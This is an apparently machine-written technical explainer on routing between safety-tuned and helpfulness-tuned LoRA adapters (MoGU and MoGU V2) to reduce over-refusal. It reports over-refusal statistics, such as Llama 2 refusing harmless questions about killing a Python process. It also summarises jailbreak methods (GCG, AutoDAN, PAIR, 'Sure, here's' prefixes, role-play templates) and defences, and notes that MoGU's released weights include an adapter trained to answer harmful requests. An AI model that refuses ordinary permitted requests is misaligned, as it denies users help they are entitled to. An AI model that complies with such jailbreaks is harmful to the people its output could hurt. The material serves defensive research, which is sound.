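# Routing between safety-tuned and helpfulness-tuned adapters to reduce over-refusal

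## Over-refusal, jailbreaks and low-rank adapters

Adapter routing is a way to make a language model refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. A developer adds adapters to a trained model. Adapters are small sets of extra weights, each trained for one behaviour, such as answering or refusing. A small network called the router then sets how strongly each adapter acts for each input. *MoGU* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first design of this kind, and other teams had extended the idea by 2026.

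### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means that a model declines a harmless request even though a safe and plausible answer exists. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, uses this definition, as do the makers of Llama, GPT and Gemini.

The clearest cases of over-refusal are harmless questions that share a word with a dangerous one, such as how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave 250 harmless prompts to the largest chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year. It answered the coke question with a warning about illegal substances. It fully refused 38% of the prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions set in games and sports, such as how to build a weapon in Minecraft, where it fully refused 24 prompts out of 25.

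Röttger and colleagues blame lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to a word such as "kill" and misses its context. They suspect that such words appeared in the safety training data almost only in harmful contexts, but they could not check because Meta has not published the data. In other cases, it is more debatable whether the model should answer. Cui and colleagues expect an answer when a shop owner asks about popular shoplifting methods, but a thief could type the same question.

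### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request that it would refuse if asked directly. Du and colleagues sort the methods into two families. Heuristic attacks rely on wording, for instance by ordering the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here's" or by putting the request inside a persuasive story. Optimisation attacks search for a working prompt automatically. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) to attach to the request, and the string often looks like gibberish. AutoDAN evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt until it works.

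Many of these attacks target the first words of the reply, because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that when GCG attacked the open model Vicuna 7B, "Sure" became by far the most likely first word. But "I", "Sorry" and "As", which usually start a refusal, stayed among the top candidates, so a defence can try to amplify them.

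### Why both refusal rates rise together

Training a model on more examples of refusal can reduce successful jailbreaks, but it changes the weights that process every request. In a simplified picture, the model gives each request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones score higher than questions about recipes, and disguised attacks score lower than blunt ones, so the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests.

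In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000, most of them refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples substantially reduced harmful answers without lowering scores on ordinary benchmarks. With 2,000, the model gave exaggeratedly cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, a problem the ordinary benchmarks did not detect.

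Instructions, like training, can make a model refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. When Röttger and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a "guardrail" system prompt, full refusals of harmful prompts rose from 23.5% to 87.5%, and full refusals of harmless ones rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

Across models, too, those that refuse more toxic prompts tend to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models by each refusal rate, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. *SSP-Bench* (2026), whose models include Gemini 3, reports 0.836 for a similar comparison.

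Such a correlation does not prove that a safer model must refuse more harmless prompts. The earliest GPT-3.5 Turbo release that Cui and colleagues tested refused 57% of the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench. The 2024 release refused only 13%, but it also refused only 62% of the toxic ones. GPT-4 refused about as few harmless prompts as the 2024 release and was much safer. The balance between safety and over-refusal also varies when models are given the same instructions. A system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse around 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones, but it made Mistral Large refuse around 20% more toxic prompts and only 10% more harmless ones. A better balance is therefore possible, and routing is one attempt to reach it.

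### Low-rank adapters

The adapters come from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to spare developers the cost of retraining a whole model. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies an input vector *h*. LoRA freezes such a matrix *W* and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The developer keeps the rank, *r*, small. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing by *r* reduces the retuning needed when the rank changes. Bianchi and colleagues trained their safety-tuned models this way with *r* = 4 and α = 16, so the correction was multiplied by 4. *A* starts with random numbers and *B* with zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

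A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, *B* and *A* hold 32,768 each, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the original. One such adapter in each of 32 layers comes to about 2.1 million numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same example sizes and gives the general count as r(d + k) for a d by k matrix at rank r.

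This saving makes the adapter less flexible. For any input, the correction *BAh* is a combination of the eight columns of *B*, so the adapter can change the layer's 4,096-dimensional output along only eight directions. Hu and colleagues found that this is often enough, and that a rank of one or two could suffice even for GPT-3.

For routing, the useful property is that the correction can stay separate from the frozen matrix. A developer may add *BA* into *W* once and for all, which removes any extra computing time. Or the model can compute the two parts side by side and add them with an adjustable strength *s*:

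Wh + s (α/r) BAh

At *s* = 0 this is exactly the base model, and at *s* = 1 the adapter has its full effect. The strength can differ between requests, and several adapters can share the same frozen matrix. Hu and colleagues noted that a system could choose adapters separately for each input when speed was not critical.

An always-on adapter, with *s* fixed at 1, is a global update that takes less compute than full fine-tuning but has the same faults. *CLEAR* (2026), which uses a routed design, compares the two on Llama 3 8B. Full safety fine-tuning raised refusals of XSTest's harmful prompts from 88.5% to 94.0%, and refusals of its harmless prompts from 2.8% to 10.8%. An always-on adapter trained on the same data raised refusals of harmless prompts to 6.4% and lowered refusals of harmful prompts to 82.5%, so it did worse than the original model on both kinds of prompt in this test.

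### Hidden states and probes

Varying an adapter's strength with the request requires some signal of what the request is. The model's hidden states can provide one. A hidden state is the vector that represents a token at a given layer, and each layer recomputes it using the tokens that came before. In Llama 2 7B the vector has 4,096 numbers. In "how do I kill a Python process" and "how do I kill a person", the hidden states are identical through "kill a" because the text so far is the same. The states after that differ, and they can distinguish a question about software from one about a person, whereas a filter that looks for the word "kill" would treat both requests the same.

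A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's hidden states, in this case whether a request is harmful. The probe in *CLEAR* is a two-layer network that takes hidden states from three middle and late layers of the unmodified model. It worked better on larger models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.78 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion weights, and 0.96 on the largest, which has 7 billion. ROC-AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The probe has fewer than a million weights, compared with 8 billion in Llama Guard 3, a stand-alone safety classifier.

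### Defences with a fixed strength

Routing was meant to improve on cruder defences, the simplest of which is an input classifier. Du and colleagues describe one built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, that labels each request harmful or harmless. If the label is harmful, the system returns a canned reply such as "Sorry, I cannot answer your question." The main model has no part in the decision. A harmless request flagged by mistake gets no answer, and a harmful request that the classifier misses faces no added defence.

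*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) describes in-context defence (ICD), which places a few harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, before every user's question. The model then tends to continue the pattern. The refusals are the same whether the user asks about explosives or gardening. When Cui and colleagues tested ICD on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, it produced the most refusals of toxic prompts among the defences they compared, and also the most refusals of harmless ones.

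SafeDecoding works on the probabilities of the reply's first tokens. Xu and colleagues first build a second, more cautious version of the model. They have the original model answer 36 harmful queries, keep the answers that GPT-4 accepts as proper refusals, and train a LoRA adapter on them. At run time both versions process the request. The method keeps only tokens that rank high in both versions, at least five of them, and gives each token *x* a new score:

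P(x) = p(x) + α (p′(x) − p(x))

Here *p* is the original model's probability, *p′* is the cautious version's, and α (unrelated to LoRA's α) is a constant that Xu and colleagues set to 3. After rescaling the scores, the model picks a token in the normal way. It uses this procedure only for the first two tokens, then switches to ordinary decoding.

Suppose, for example, that under a jailbreak the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "I" (as in "I cannot") 0.05, while the cautious version gives them 0.30 and 0.60. The new scores are −0.90 for "Sure" and 1.70 for "I", so the reply opens with a refusal.

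Xu and colleagues expect both versions to respond alike to a harmless request, so that the difference term nearly vanishes. But suppose a harmless request resembles a harmful one, and the cautious version gives 0.50 to "Sure" and 0.40 to "I", while the original model gives them 0.90 and 0.05. Both versions favor answering, yet the formula gives −0.30 for "Sure" and 1.10 for "I", and the user gets a refusal. The coefficient of 3 amplifies the cautious version's mistaken shifts toward refusal as much as its correct ones, and the method does not lower it when the request is plainly safe.

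### How studies measure refusal and harm

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a response counted as non-refusing or harmful. Xu and colleagues and Du and colleagues both use a quick method that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as a successful attack otherwise. This method wrongly counts an off-topic ramble as a successful attack, and a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal. Xu and colleagues saw models under SafeDecoding refuse first and comply later in 31 of 250 responses.

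Both teams therefore also have GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and report the average. A model that neither refuses nor writes anything usable can have a high ASR but a harmfulness score near 1. The harmful prompts often come from AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt malicious instructions, used either verbatim or inside a jailbreak.

To test responses to harmless prompts, Du and colleagues count refusal phrases in the replies to 800 instructions from Just-Eval, a test of general problem-solving. GPT-4 also grades the replies from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. A low refusal count shows that a model does not refuse indiscriminately, but whether it refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones remains largely untested, because Just-Eval does not specifically target such prompts.

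XSTest does. It has 25 harmless prompts in each of ten types, among them homonyms, figures of speech, definitions and historical events, and 200 harmful contrasts made with minimal edits, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A good model refuses few of the first set and nearly all of the second. Three cautions apply:

- Phrase-matching can err in either direction. It put GPT-4's refusals of harmless prompts at 13.2%, where hand-labelling found 6.4% full and 2% partial refusals. One reply counted as a refusal because it began with condolences for a dead hamster. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, phrase-matching gave 48.4%, where hand-labelling found 59.6%, full and partial refusals together.
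- The set is small. One prompt is worth 0.4 percentage points, so a gap of two points between systems amounts to five prompts.
- It has aged. Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of the harmless prompts properly, according to Cui and colleagues, and in *SSP-Bench* model rankings on XSTest had a weak negative correlation with rankings on its own, newer over-refusal questions.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the main test on the harmful side, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and a classifier trained to decide whether a reply attempts the behaviour. Failed attempts count, because the aim is to measure willingness rather than skill. Mazeika and colleagues also distrusted phrase-matching because changing how many tokens the model may write moved ASR by up to 30%. One of the 18 attack methods in HarmBench just sends the request undisguised, so a low HarmBench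 ASR is evidence about jailbreaks only if the study used one of the others.

### The question in two halves

The case for routing depends on whether a routed model refuses fewer harmless requests than the same model with an always-on adapter or a fixed-strength defence, while resisting jailbreaks equally well. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a model that answers everything never over-refuses, and Röttger and colleagues point out that a model refusing every prompt would be perfectly harmless but completely useless. Both therefore need to be tested on the same model with the same router setting.

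## MoGU: training two opposed adapters and the router that mixes them

Du and colleagues presented MoGU ("Mixing of Glad and Unwilling Responders") at NeurIPS 2024. They trained two LoRA adapters on an open chat model. Switching on one gives the glad expert, which answers every request, even harmful ones, and the other gives the unwilling expert, which refuses every request, even harmless ones. They then froze both adapters and trained a router in every layer to set how much each expert contributes at each token. They did this for five models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon, Dolphin and Baichuan 2.

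The router sits inside the model because of earlier work on hidden states. In their talk slides, Du and colleagues cite studies in which a probe on a model's last layer separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly. Jailbreaks still succeed, so a model can encode that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. MoGU is an attempt to make the model's behaviour depend on that information. It produces a weighted mix rather than the yes-or-no decision of an input classifier.

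### Four kinds of training pair

The training set holds only 600 instructions. Half are harmless and come from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. The other half are harmful and come from AdvBench, whose remaining 220 instructions Du and colleagues kept for testing. Every instruction has one response that answers it and one that refuses it, which makes four kinds of pair:

| Pair | Source of the response | Use in training |
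|---|---|---|
| Harmless instruction, answer | The base model's own answer, or one by GPT-4 where the model refused | Response to avoid for the unwilling expert; correct response for the router |
| Harmless instruction, refusal | GPT-4 | Correct response for the unwilling expert |
| Harmful instruction, answer | AdvBench, which supplies answers written by people | Correct response for the glad expert |
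| Harmful instruction, refusal | The base model's own refusal, or one by GPT-4 where the model complied | Response to avoid for the glad expert; correct response for the router |

GPT-4 does not normally refuse harmless instructions, so Du and colleagues prompted it to do so with an example in which a request to name the five members of the UN Security Council is met with an apology and a refusal. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) add in the follow-up paper, *MoGU V2*, that training uses only the first sentence of each response, which keeps the amount of computation low.

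MoGU's router is trained on 300 general harmless instructions and 300 openly malicious ones. None of the malicious instructions contains a jailbreak, so any protection MoGU gives against jailbreaks must generalize from undisguised requests to disguised ones. The harmless instructions were not chosen for alarming vocabulary, so these examples would do little to teach the router that killing a Python process differs from killing a person.

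### Why each expert goes to an extreme

Du and colleagues train the glad expert to answer harmful instructions, reasoning that a model willing to answer those will answer anything. They train the unwilling expert to refuse harmless instructions, since a model that declines to name the members of the Security Council should also decline a request for a weapon. Training on answers to harmless requests and refusals of harmful ones would change little, because a chat model such as Llama 2 already answers most harmless requests and refuses most blunt harmful ones. The router also needs experts that behave differently, because if they behaved alike, every mixture of them would too. Du and colleagues report results only for the mixed model, so it is unclear how close the glad expert comes to answering everything or the unwilling expert to refusing everything.

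Both adapters have rank 8 and α = 16, so the model doubles each correction before adding it. They act on only the output projection in each layer. A transformer's attention step uses query, key and value matrices to gather information from earlier tokens, and the output projection turns this information into the vector that the layer adds to the token's hidden state. In 2024 Du and colleagues knew of no research on which matrices matter most for safety and chose this one to explore. In 2025 Du and colleagues explained the choice by saying that the output projection is a separate linear step, whereas the other three matrices are entangled in the attention mechanism.

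The training loss compares two responses to the same instruction. Write CE for cross-entropy, which is normally the average, over the tokens of a response, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token. It is low when the model finds the response likely. The two losses are:

L_glad = average over harmful instructions of CE(answer) / CE(refusal)

L_unwill = average over harmless instructions of CE(refusal) / CE(answer)

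Suppose that during training the glad expert has a cross-entropy of 0.5 on the answer to a harmful instruction, or a typical probability of about 0.61 per token. If its cross-entropy on the refusal is 0.6, or about 0.55 per token, the two responses have similar per-token probabilities, and the ratio is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If its cross-entropy on the refusal is 3.0, or about 0.05 per token, the expert almost never refuses, and the ratio is 0.5 / 3.0 = 0.17. An ordinary loss measures only the answer, so it would be 0.5 in both cases, while the ratio distinguishes an expert that can answer from one that does so almost every time.

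The ratio also shifts training from mainly making the unwanted response less likely to mainly making the wanted one more likely. Let *a* be the cross-entropy of the wanted response and *b* that of the unwanted one. The loss *a*/*b* has slope 1/*b* in *a* and −*a*/*b*² in *b*, so the pressure against the unwanted response is *a*/*b* times the pressure toward the wanted one. A model that still refuses might start at *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 0.5, where the pressure against refusing is four times as strong as the pressure toward answering. By the time it reaches *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2.0, the pressure toward answering is four times as strong as the pressure against refusing.

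### The router

Each layer has its own router, and each router consists of two networks of the same shape, one for each expert. For a given token, let *h* be the vector of 4,096 numbers (in Llama 2 7B) that enters the output projection. The weight for the glad expert is:

w_glad = σ((hUV + b₁)W + b₂)

The weight for the unwilling expert, w_unwill, has the same formula with separately trained parameters. *U* is a 4096 by 512 matrix, *V* is 512 by 4096, *W* is a column of 4,096 numbers, and b₁ and b₂ are trained constants. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, it turns 0 into 0.5, 2 into 0.88 and −2 into 0.12. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so every token gets 64 weights, two per layer.

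The formula as published is simpler than it looks, because it has no non-linear step between the matrices. The product *UVW* is just one column of 4,096 numbers, *v*, and the constants combine into a single number, *c*:

w_glad = σ(h·v + c)

Each half of the router is therefore a linear probe. It adds up the 4,096 entries of *h* with fixed coefficients and converts the total into a weight. It can separate harmful from harmless requests along a single direction in the model's internal space, but it cannot combine features in more complicated ways, such as treating a violent word as harmless when a second feature indicates software. Earlier layers would have to combine them before *h* reaches the router, which they often can because attention has already mixed in information from the whole text so far.

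### Mixing the two outputs

The layer computes the output of each expert and adds them, weighted:

o = w_glad · o_glad + w_unwill · o_unwill

Each expert's output is the base model's output plus that adapter's change. Writing *o_base* for the first and Δ for the second, the sum expands to:

o = (w_glad + w_unwill) · o_base + w_glad · Δ_glad + w_unwill · Δ_unwill

The base output is thus multiplied by the sum of the two weights. This sum need not equal 1, because two separate sigmoids produce the weights. A softmax, the usual way to turn scores into shares, would have made them sum to 1. Du and colleagues illustrate the router with a request for a pizza recipe and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which do sum to 1, but the trained router can also give 0.7 and 0.7.

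For example, if the output were one number instead of 4,096, the base output might be 2.0, and the glad adapter might change it by −1.5 and the unwilling adapter by +1.5. The glad expert alone would then give 0.5, and the unwilling expert alone 3.5.

| w_glad | w_unwill | Base output × sum of weights | Weighted changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0 | −1.35 + 0.15 = −1.2 | 0.8 |
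| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0 | −0.15 + 1.35 = +1.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 × 1.4 = 2.8 | −1.05 + 1.05 = 0 | 2.8 |

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 bring the output close to the glad expert's, and the reverse weights bring it close to the unwilling expert's. With weights of 0.7 and 0.7, the two adapters' changes cancel, but the result is 2.8 instead of the base model's 2.0 because the weights sum to 1.4. Weights of 0.3 and 0.3 would give 1.2. In the full model, the layer adds this output to the rest of the token's hidden state, so a sum above 1 gives the attention step a larger share of the total than it had in training, and a sum below 1 gives it a smaller share. Each adapter can change the output along only eight directions, but this rescaling affects the whole base output.

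MoGU also has no setting that switches it off. A single adapter with strength *s* leaves the base model unchanged at *s* = 0, but setting both of MoGU's weights to 0 would remove the attention output entirely. MoGU reproduces the base model's output exactly only if the weights add up to 1 and the weighted changes cancel, as they do in the example at 0.5 and 0.5. Two real adapters trained on different data would rarely cancel exactly. On a plainly harmless request, the router is trained to put full weight on the glad expert, so while the router is active, the model is meant to behave like a version of itself trained to answer harmful requests.

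### Training the router

With the experts and the base model frozen, training changes only the router. It uses the two uncrossed kinds of pair, harmless instructions with answers and harmful instructions with refusals, and a loss with two parts. The first part, L_response, is the ordinary cross-entropy of the correct response, averaged over all 600 pairs. The second is a penalty on the weights themselves:

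For a harmless instruction: L_weights = |1 − w_glad| + |w_unwill|

For a harmful instruction: L_weights = |w_glad| + |1 − w_unwill|

The total loss is L_response + λ L_weights, with λ = 2. Du and colleagues average the penalty over the routers in all layers.

On a harmless instruction, router weights of (0.9, 0.1), with the glad weight first, give a penalty of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the loss. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give a penalty of 1, which adds 2. If the response loss is 0.3 in both cases, the totals are 0.7 and 2.3, so an undecided router has a much higher loss even when the model already gives the right reply.

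However, the penalty depends only on the difference between the weights, not on their sum. Because both weights lie between 0 and 1, the expression simplifies to 1 − (w_glad − w_unwill) for a harmless instruction and 1 + (w_glad − w_unwill) for a harmful one. Weights of (0.7, 0.7), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.2) therefore all have a penalty of 1 on either kind of instruction. When the router strongly favors one adapter, the weights end up near (1, 0) or (0, 1), so their sum is close to 1. When it doesn't, only the response loss limits the rescaling in the third row of the table.

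The use of absolute differences also pushes the router toward an all-or-nothing choice on ambiguous requests. Suppose that a certain kind of hidden state comes from harmless requests 60% of the time and from harmful ones 40% of the time. With D = w_glad − w_unwill, the expected penalty is 0.6(1 − D) + 0.4(1 + D) = 1 − 0.2D, which is lowest at D = 1, where the glad expert gets full weight. With squared differences, the penalty would be lowest at weights of (0.6, 0.4), which match the proportions of harmless and harmful requests. The response loss acts on the same weights, so the trained router need not go as far as D = 1, but the absolute penalty still discourages mixtures that reflect doubt.

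### Only the first five tokens

At inference, MoGU generates only the first five tokens of a reply, and the base model generates the rest. Du and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the opening is important, since a reply that starts with a refusal usually stays harmless, and that running the extra weights takes more computation.

Before MoGU, Xu and colleagues restricted SafeDecoding to the first two tokens because steering every token would be slow and could make a model overly conservative with ordinary users. Many jailbreaks target the opening words of a response, so a defence can concentrate there too. In their tests on Vicuna, attack success rate and harmfulness changed little once they steered two tokens or more. SafeDecoding slowed generation by only 3% on Llama 2 and 7% on Vicuna. Du and colleagues chose to steer the first five tokens in MoGU without comparing other values.

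Five tokens cover little more than "I'm sorry, but". The base model then continues from that apology, most naturally with a refusal. On a harmless request, the five-token limit also restricts the influence of the glad expert. The base model writes 295 tokens of a 300-token reply, so the quality of the answer depends mostly on the base model.

When Du and colleagues asked Vicuna why turkeys became the official food of Thanksgiving, the version with SafeDecoding apologised and declined, while the version with MoGU began, "Yes, I can tell you about the history of Thanksgiving", exactly as undefended Vicuna did. When they asked for a phishing email, undefended Vicuna wrote one and both defended versions refused. Handing over to the base model after the fifth token is risky, because nothing steers the rest of the reply.

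### Counting the added parameters

For each layer, Du and colleagues count three groups of new numbers. With a hidden size of 4,096, a router width of 512 and an adapter rank of 8, they are:

- The matrices *U* and *V* for both halves of the router: 4 × 4,096 × 512 = 8,388,608.
- The smaller router terms: 8 × 4,096 = 32,768.
- The two adapters, with two matrices each: 4 × 4,096 × 8 = 131,072.

The total is 8,552,448 parameters per layer, or 273,678,336 across 32 layers. The arithmetic is correct, and the result is about 3.91% of 7 billion. The middle term is harder to reconstruct, because the two *W* columns need only 2 × 4,096 numbers. Du and colleagues (2025) use that figure, which lowers the total to 272.89 million, a negligible difference of about 0.3%.

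The two adapters together have 4.2 million parameters, or 1.5% of the total, and the router has nearly all the rest. If each half of the router amounts to one direction and one constant, as the published formula implies, 4,097 parameters per half would be enough to express anything it can do. That makes 262,208 for the whole model, roughly a thousandth of what the router uses. The larger matrices can still affect training, because gradient descent on the factors of a matrix product follows a different path from gradient descent on the product itself.

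Du and colleagues tested router widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. A width of 512 gave the best defence on Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, though Llama 2 and Vicuna also did well at 128 and 256. They suggest that fewer parameters might be enough. Given the formula, the width doesn't affect which weights the router can produce, so any differences between the four settings must come from training or chance.

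### What happens without each part

To test which parts of the design matter, Du and colleagues trained versions of MoGU that each lacked one part and measured their ASR on seven sets of harmful prompts. Two sets contain plain requests: 220 held-out instructions from AdvBench and 200 malicious instructions from Just-Eval. The other five use jailbreaks: AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR with 50 prompts each, and two fixed templates with 100 prompts each. One template, SAP30, sets up a role-play, and the other tells the model to begin with "Absolutely! Here's". The table gives the unweighted average over the seven sets, with the undefended models in the last row.

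| Version | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MoGU | 0.29% | 2.36% | 10.49% |
| Without the contrastive term | 1.50% | 9.64% | 10.13% |
| Without the weight penalty | 4.49% | 33.36% | 23.10% |
| No defence | 2.14% | 38.86% | 61.77% |

The contrastive term is the denominator of the ratio loss. Without it, the experts train on the ordinary cross-entropy of the wanted response. Attacks on Vicuna then succeed about four times as often, and the increase comes from the jailbreaks, especially AutoDAN (from 8% to 24%) and the "Absolutely!" template (from 0% to 16%). On Falcon the average barely moves, but ASR rises from 4% to 28% under GCG and falls from 32% to 10% under AutoDAN. With 50 prompts per attack, those shifts are 12 and 11 prompts. The term clearly helps Vicuna and probably Llama 2, whereas it seems to make Falcon less vulnerable to GCG but more vulnerable to AutoDAN.

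The weight penalty matters far more. Without it, Vicuna's ASR is 33.36%, close to the undefended model's 38.86%. The most likely explanation is the training data. The router's correct responses are mostly the base model's own, so a router that stays near the base model by giving both experts about half the weight already has a low response loss. Undefended Vicuna has an ASR of only 5.5% on 220 plain AdvBench requests, so it had little to learn from the harmful pairs. The training set contains no jailbreaks, the one case where a push toward refusal would have lowered the loss. The penalty pushes the router to weight the experts differently even when the response is already correct, and that separation carries over to jailbreaks.

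Falcon fits this account. Its undefended ASR on the same AdvBench requests is 55.91%, so there was much for the response loss alone to correct, and the router trained without the penalty still lowers its average ASR from 61.77% to 23.10%. Llama 2 also fits. Its undefended ASR on AdvBench is zero, and the router trained without the penalty makes it slightly less safe, raising its average ASR from 2.14% to 4.49% and its ASR under SAP30 from 0% to 14%. A mixture that includes an expert trained to answer harmful requests can be less safe than the original model if the router gives that expert too much weight.

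These figures come from single runs scored by phrase matching, and the comparison measures only ASR. Du and colleagues do not report how often the reduced versions refuse harmless requests, so the ablation cannot show whether the weight penalty, which does most to stop jailbreaks, also raises over-refusal. With the full version of MoGU, Llama 2's rate of refusal phrases on harmless prompts rose slightly, from 14.00% to 16.50%.

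### The weights in use

Du and colleagues also checked whether the router favors the appropriate expert for each type of prompt. They ran 350 jailbreak prompts and 800 harmless Just-Eval instructions through the routed versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, and averaged each expert's weight for each prompt. In all three models, the unwilling expert received the higher weight on jailbreak prompts and the glad expert did on harmless ones. They show the distributions in box plots but describe only the direction in the text, without medians or the degree of overlap.

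This is good evidence that the router responds to more than blunt wording, because all 350 harmful prompts carry jailbreaks and none of the training prompts did. It is weaker evidence about over-refusal, because a typical harmless prompt in the test asks for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. A router could give that question the right weights and still misjudge one about how to kill a Python process. Averaging across layers also hides where the decision takes place. The average could be the same whether the routers in a few late layers switched sharply while the others stayed near the middle, or every layer leaned slightly the right way.

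### Limitations that Du and colleagues acknowledge

Du and colleagues (2024) do not know whether the method would work as well on matrices other than the output projection. They also do not know whether all the added parameters contribute or whether some could be pruned. They add that no improvement of this kind eliminates every safety risk.

A year later, Du and colleagues described the first design's parameters as redundant, because it places a router in every layer, although studies of hidden states suggest that not every layer clearly distinguishes harmful requests. They also found its performance limited on several models, particularly those that write out their reasoning before answering. They suggest one possible cause is that the rest of the model stays frozen while the router trains, so the hidden states cannot adapt to the router.

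As of November 2025, MoGU's public repository offered Du and colleagues' weights and inference code for Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, while the training data and training code were planned but not yet released. MoGU needs both adapters to work, so anyone who downloads a working copy also gets an adapter trained to answer harmful requests.

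## MoGU V2: routers in fewer layers, trained together with the model

In September 2025, Du and colleagues published MoGU V2 to correct two faults in the original MoGU. The first design had redundant routers because every layer had one, and it kept the model frozen while the routers trained.

Freezing the model could limit how well the router separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Each router weight is σ(h·v + c), where *h* is the vector the router takes as input. With the model frozen, training can change only *v* and *c*. Suppose that with the best *v*, harmless requests score between 0 and 2 and harmful ones between 1 and 3. No value of *c* separates them, because a request that scores 1.5 could be either. If training can also change how the model computes *h*, it may be able to shift the harmless scores to between −2 and 0 and the harmful scores to between 2 and 4.

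### Which layers separate harmful from harmless requests

To decide where routers were worth having, Du and colleagues ran a probing study on nine models, with sizes from half a billion to 7 billion weights. They used 200 pairs of instructions, each pair with one harmless and one harmful member, and kept 100 pairs for training and 100 for testing. For every instruction they recorded the hidden state of the last token at each layer. They then trained a separate classifier for each layer:

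C(h) = σ(W₂(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

*W₁* is a square matrix as wide as the hidden state, and *W₂* reduces the result to one number. Like the router, this classifier has no non-linear step between its matrices, so it is a linear probe. Its score is therefore a reasonable guide to what a router in the same layer could do. In all nine models, the classifiers improved with depth and did well throughout the second half of the layers.

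Du and colleagues say that not every layer encodes these features clearly, but the earlier work they cite gives this claim only weak support. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers on every layer of models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found accuracy above 95% after the first few layers. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a linear classifier sorted prompts into harmless, harmful and jailbreak with 31% accuracy before the first layer, which is about chance, 85% after the first layer and 98% after the third.

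The choice of prompts may explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues took harmful prompts from public test sets and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the harmless ones, so topic and style alone could have been enough to tell many of them apart. Du and colleagues used paired instructions from what they call a fine-grained security dataset. If the members of a pair resemble each other, a model may need more layers to distinguish them. This matters for over-refusal, where the difficult requests are harmless ones that look harmful.

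Another result from Zhou and colleagues gives a better argument for late routers. They decoded the hidden states of safety-trained models into words and found that the middle layers, roughly 16 to 24 of 32, associate harmful requests with negative words and harmless ones with positive words. Later layers turn these into the opening of a refusal or an answer. Jailbreaks left the recognition of harm in the early layers largely intact but disrupted the association in the middle layers. When they replaced a state in layer 23 with one from a harmless prompt about editing photos, the model shifted toward agreeing. Routers in the second half of a model act at about the point where jailbreaks disrupt this association, so they might restore a refusal there.

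### The two changes

MoGU V2 places routers, and the glad and unwilling adapters they control, only in the second half of the layers, which is the last 16 in a 32-layer model. The first 16 layers use the base model's own output projections.

The second change adds a LoRA adapter to the query matrix and another to the key matrix in every layer, and trains them together with the router on the same loss. In attention, the model compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much information to take from each, so changing these two matrices changes which earlier words affect a hidden state. In "how do I kill a Python process", for example, training could increase the influence of "Python" on the state that the router reads. Du and colleagues chose these matrices because they feed directly into the output projection, where the router acts, and because earlier work on fine-tuning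 often got large gains from training them.

No router controls the new query and key adapters, so they act at full strength on every request while MoGU V2 writes the first five tokens. The base model then writes the rest, as before. V2 therefore contains a small adapter that is always active, although routing was meant to avoid a fixed change to every request. Half of its training data are harmless instructions with answers, which should limit any general drift toward refusal.

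### The parameter count for Llama 2 7B

Du and colleagues give formulas for the number of parameters each design adds. In these formulas, *d* is the hidden size (4,096 in Llama 2 7B), *m* is the router width (512), *r* is the adapter rank (8) and *L* is the number of layers (32).

| Part | MoGU | MoGU V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Routers | (4dm + 2d)L = 268,697,600 | (2dm + d)L = 134,348,800 |
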